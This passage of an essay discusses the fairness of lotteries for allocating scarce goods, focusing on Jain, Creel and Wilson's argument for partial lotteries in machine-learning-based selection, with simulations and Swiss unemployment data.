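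Vaccine 2 improves every child's prospects, but the draw reduces the third-ranked applicant's chance of getting the job from certainty to one-third. If the ranking gave that applicant a right to the job, the applicant could complain of losing a two-thirds chance of it, while the other two could complain only that the ranking denied each of them a one-third chance. The argument therefore works only if the difference in scores is too small or uncertain to give the third-ranked applicant a better claim.

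A draw also cannot excuse an unnecessary burden, as Dworkin argued about charging double tuition by lot. On Steuwer's view, the draw must also involve real chance. A secret rule that picks people by birthday would look random to the applicants, but it would have settled who lost before the draw began.

### Randomising algorithmic decisions

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) recommends lotteries for many decisions of this kind, but not for criminal trials, where courts must judge each defendant separately. The paper relies on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which people have claims to a good because of need, merit or desert. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a draw overrides the other's claim. A draw gives the loser a chance at the kidney, which Broome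 calls "surrogate satisfaction" and considers the next best thing to receiving it.

Broome argues that if fairness requires equal chances for people with equal claims, it would be odd for it to allow no chance at all for someone whose claim is slightly weaker. Jain and colleagues derive two conditions from this: people with stronger claims should have better chances, and everyone with a claim should have some chance. Ordinary ranking breaks the second condition. Brad Hooker objects that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to a patient who would only lose a finger without it, rather than to one who would die, which he considers a great unfairness.

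Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery. Suppose a programme has 250 places for 1,000 people. It gives 125 places to the people with the strongest claims and holds a weighted lottery among the next 250 people for the other 125 places. Everybody ranked below 375th is excluded because their claims are the weakest.

They also give a reason for lotteries that does not depend on Broome. Predictions of people's claims are uncertain, and a strict ranking treats small differences as reliable. Retraining a model on a slightly different sample can change who ranks first. This is the most persuasive argument for using lotteries with software, because it applies even if an institution cares only about results. Such an institution may lose less by randomising than it seems to.

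In simulations where the scores measured people's claims exactly, the partial lottery reduced the expected success rate of those selected by less than 5 percentage points, whatever the share of people selected. A full weighted lottery reduced it by more. Jain and colleagues also used Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people who had received no assistance. Of these people, 44 per cent stayed out of work for at least a year, as did 63 per cent of the quarter with the highest predicted risk. Giving out half of the places by partial lottery lowered the second figure by 0.8 points, or two people in every 250 selected.

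Choosing the lottery's entrants by how uncertain their predictions were lowered the success rate even less. Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of a model on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all eleven ranked in the top quarter got a place, and a lottery among those whom only some of the versions ranked that high filled the remaining places. With one type of model, nearly a third of the places were filled by lottery, and the success rate fell by only 0.2 points.

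The Swiss test measures how well each method finds people who will stay unemployed, not how much a training course would help them. It therefore does not show how much less benefit a lottery would produce if the people most at risk were not those the course helped most.

### When the same people lose every lottery

Jain and colleagues also hope that lotteries will help people whom every institution turns down. In one simulation, a partial lottery that lowered expected success by 2 per cent reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than a fifth, provided there were at least three decision-makers.

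How much a lottery helps depends on who may enter. Suppose ten employers each interview 250 of the same 1,000 applicants and use identical scores. With a strict ranking, 750 people get no interviews. With the partial lottery, the 625 people at the bottom still get none, because they never enter a draw, while almost everybody in the middle gets at least one. If all 1,000 had equal chances, only about 56 would get no interviews, but the employers would lose much more.

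Weighted lotteries that everyone can enter have a similar weakness. Someone with a 6 per cent chance at each of the ten employers has a 54 per cent chance of getting no interview. If the scores understate what people from a certain background can do, the same error lowers their chances in every draw. Each draw may look fair on its own, but over a career these people's position is much closer to that of the doomed children than to that of the luckless ones.

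An institution that makes repeated allocations could give people better odds each time they lose, much as a kidney waiting list can take account of how long patients have waited. Separate employers could do this only by sharing records of whom they rejected, and some might use those records to reject the same people again.
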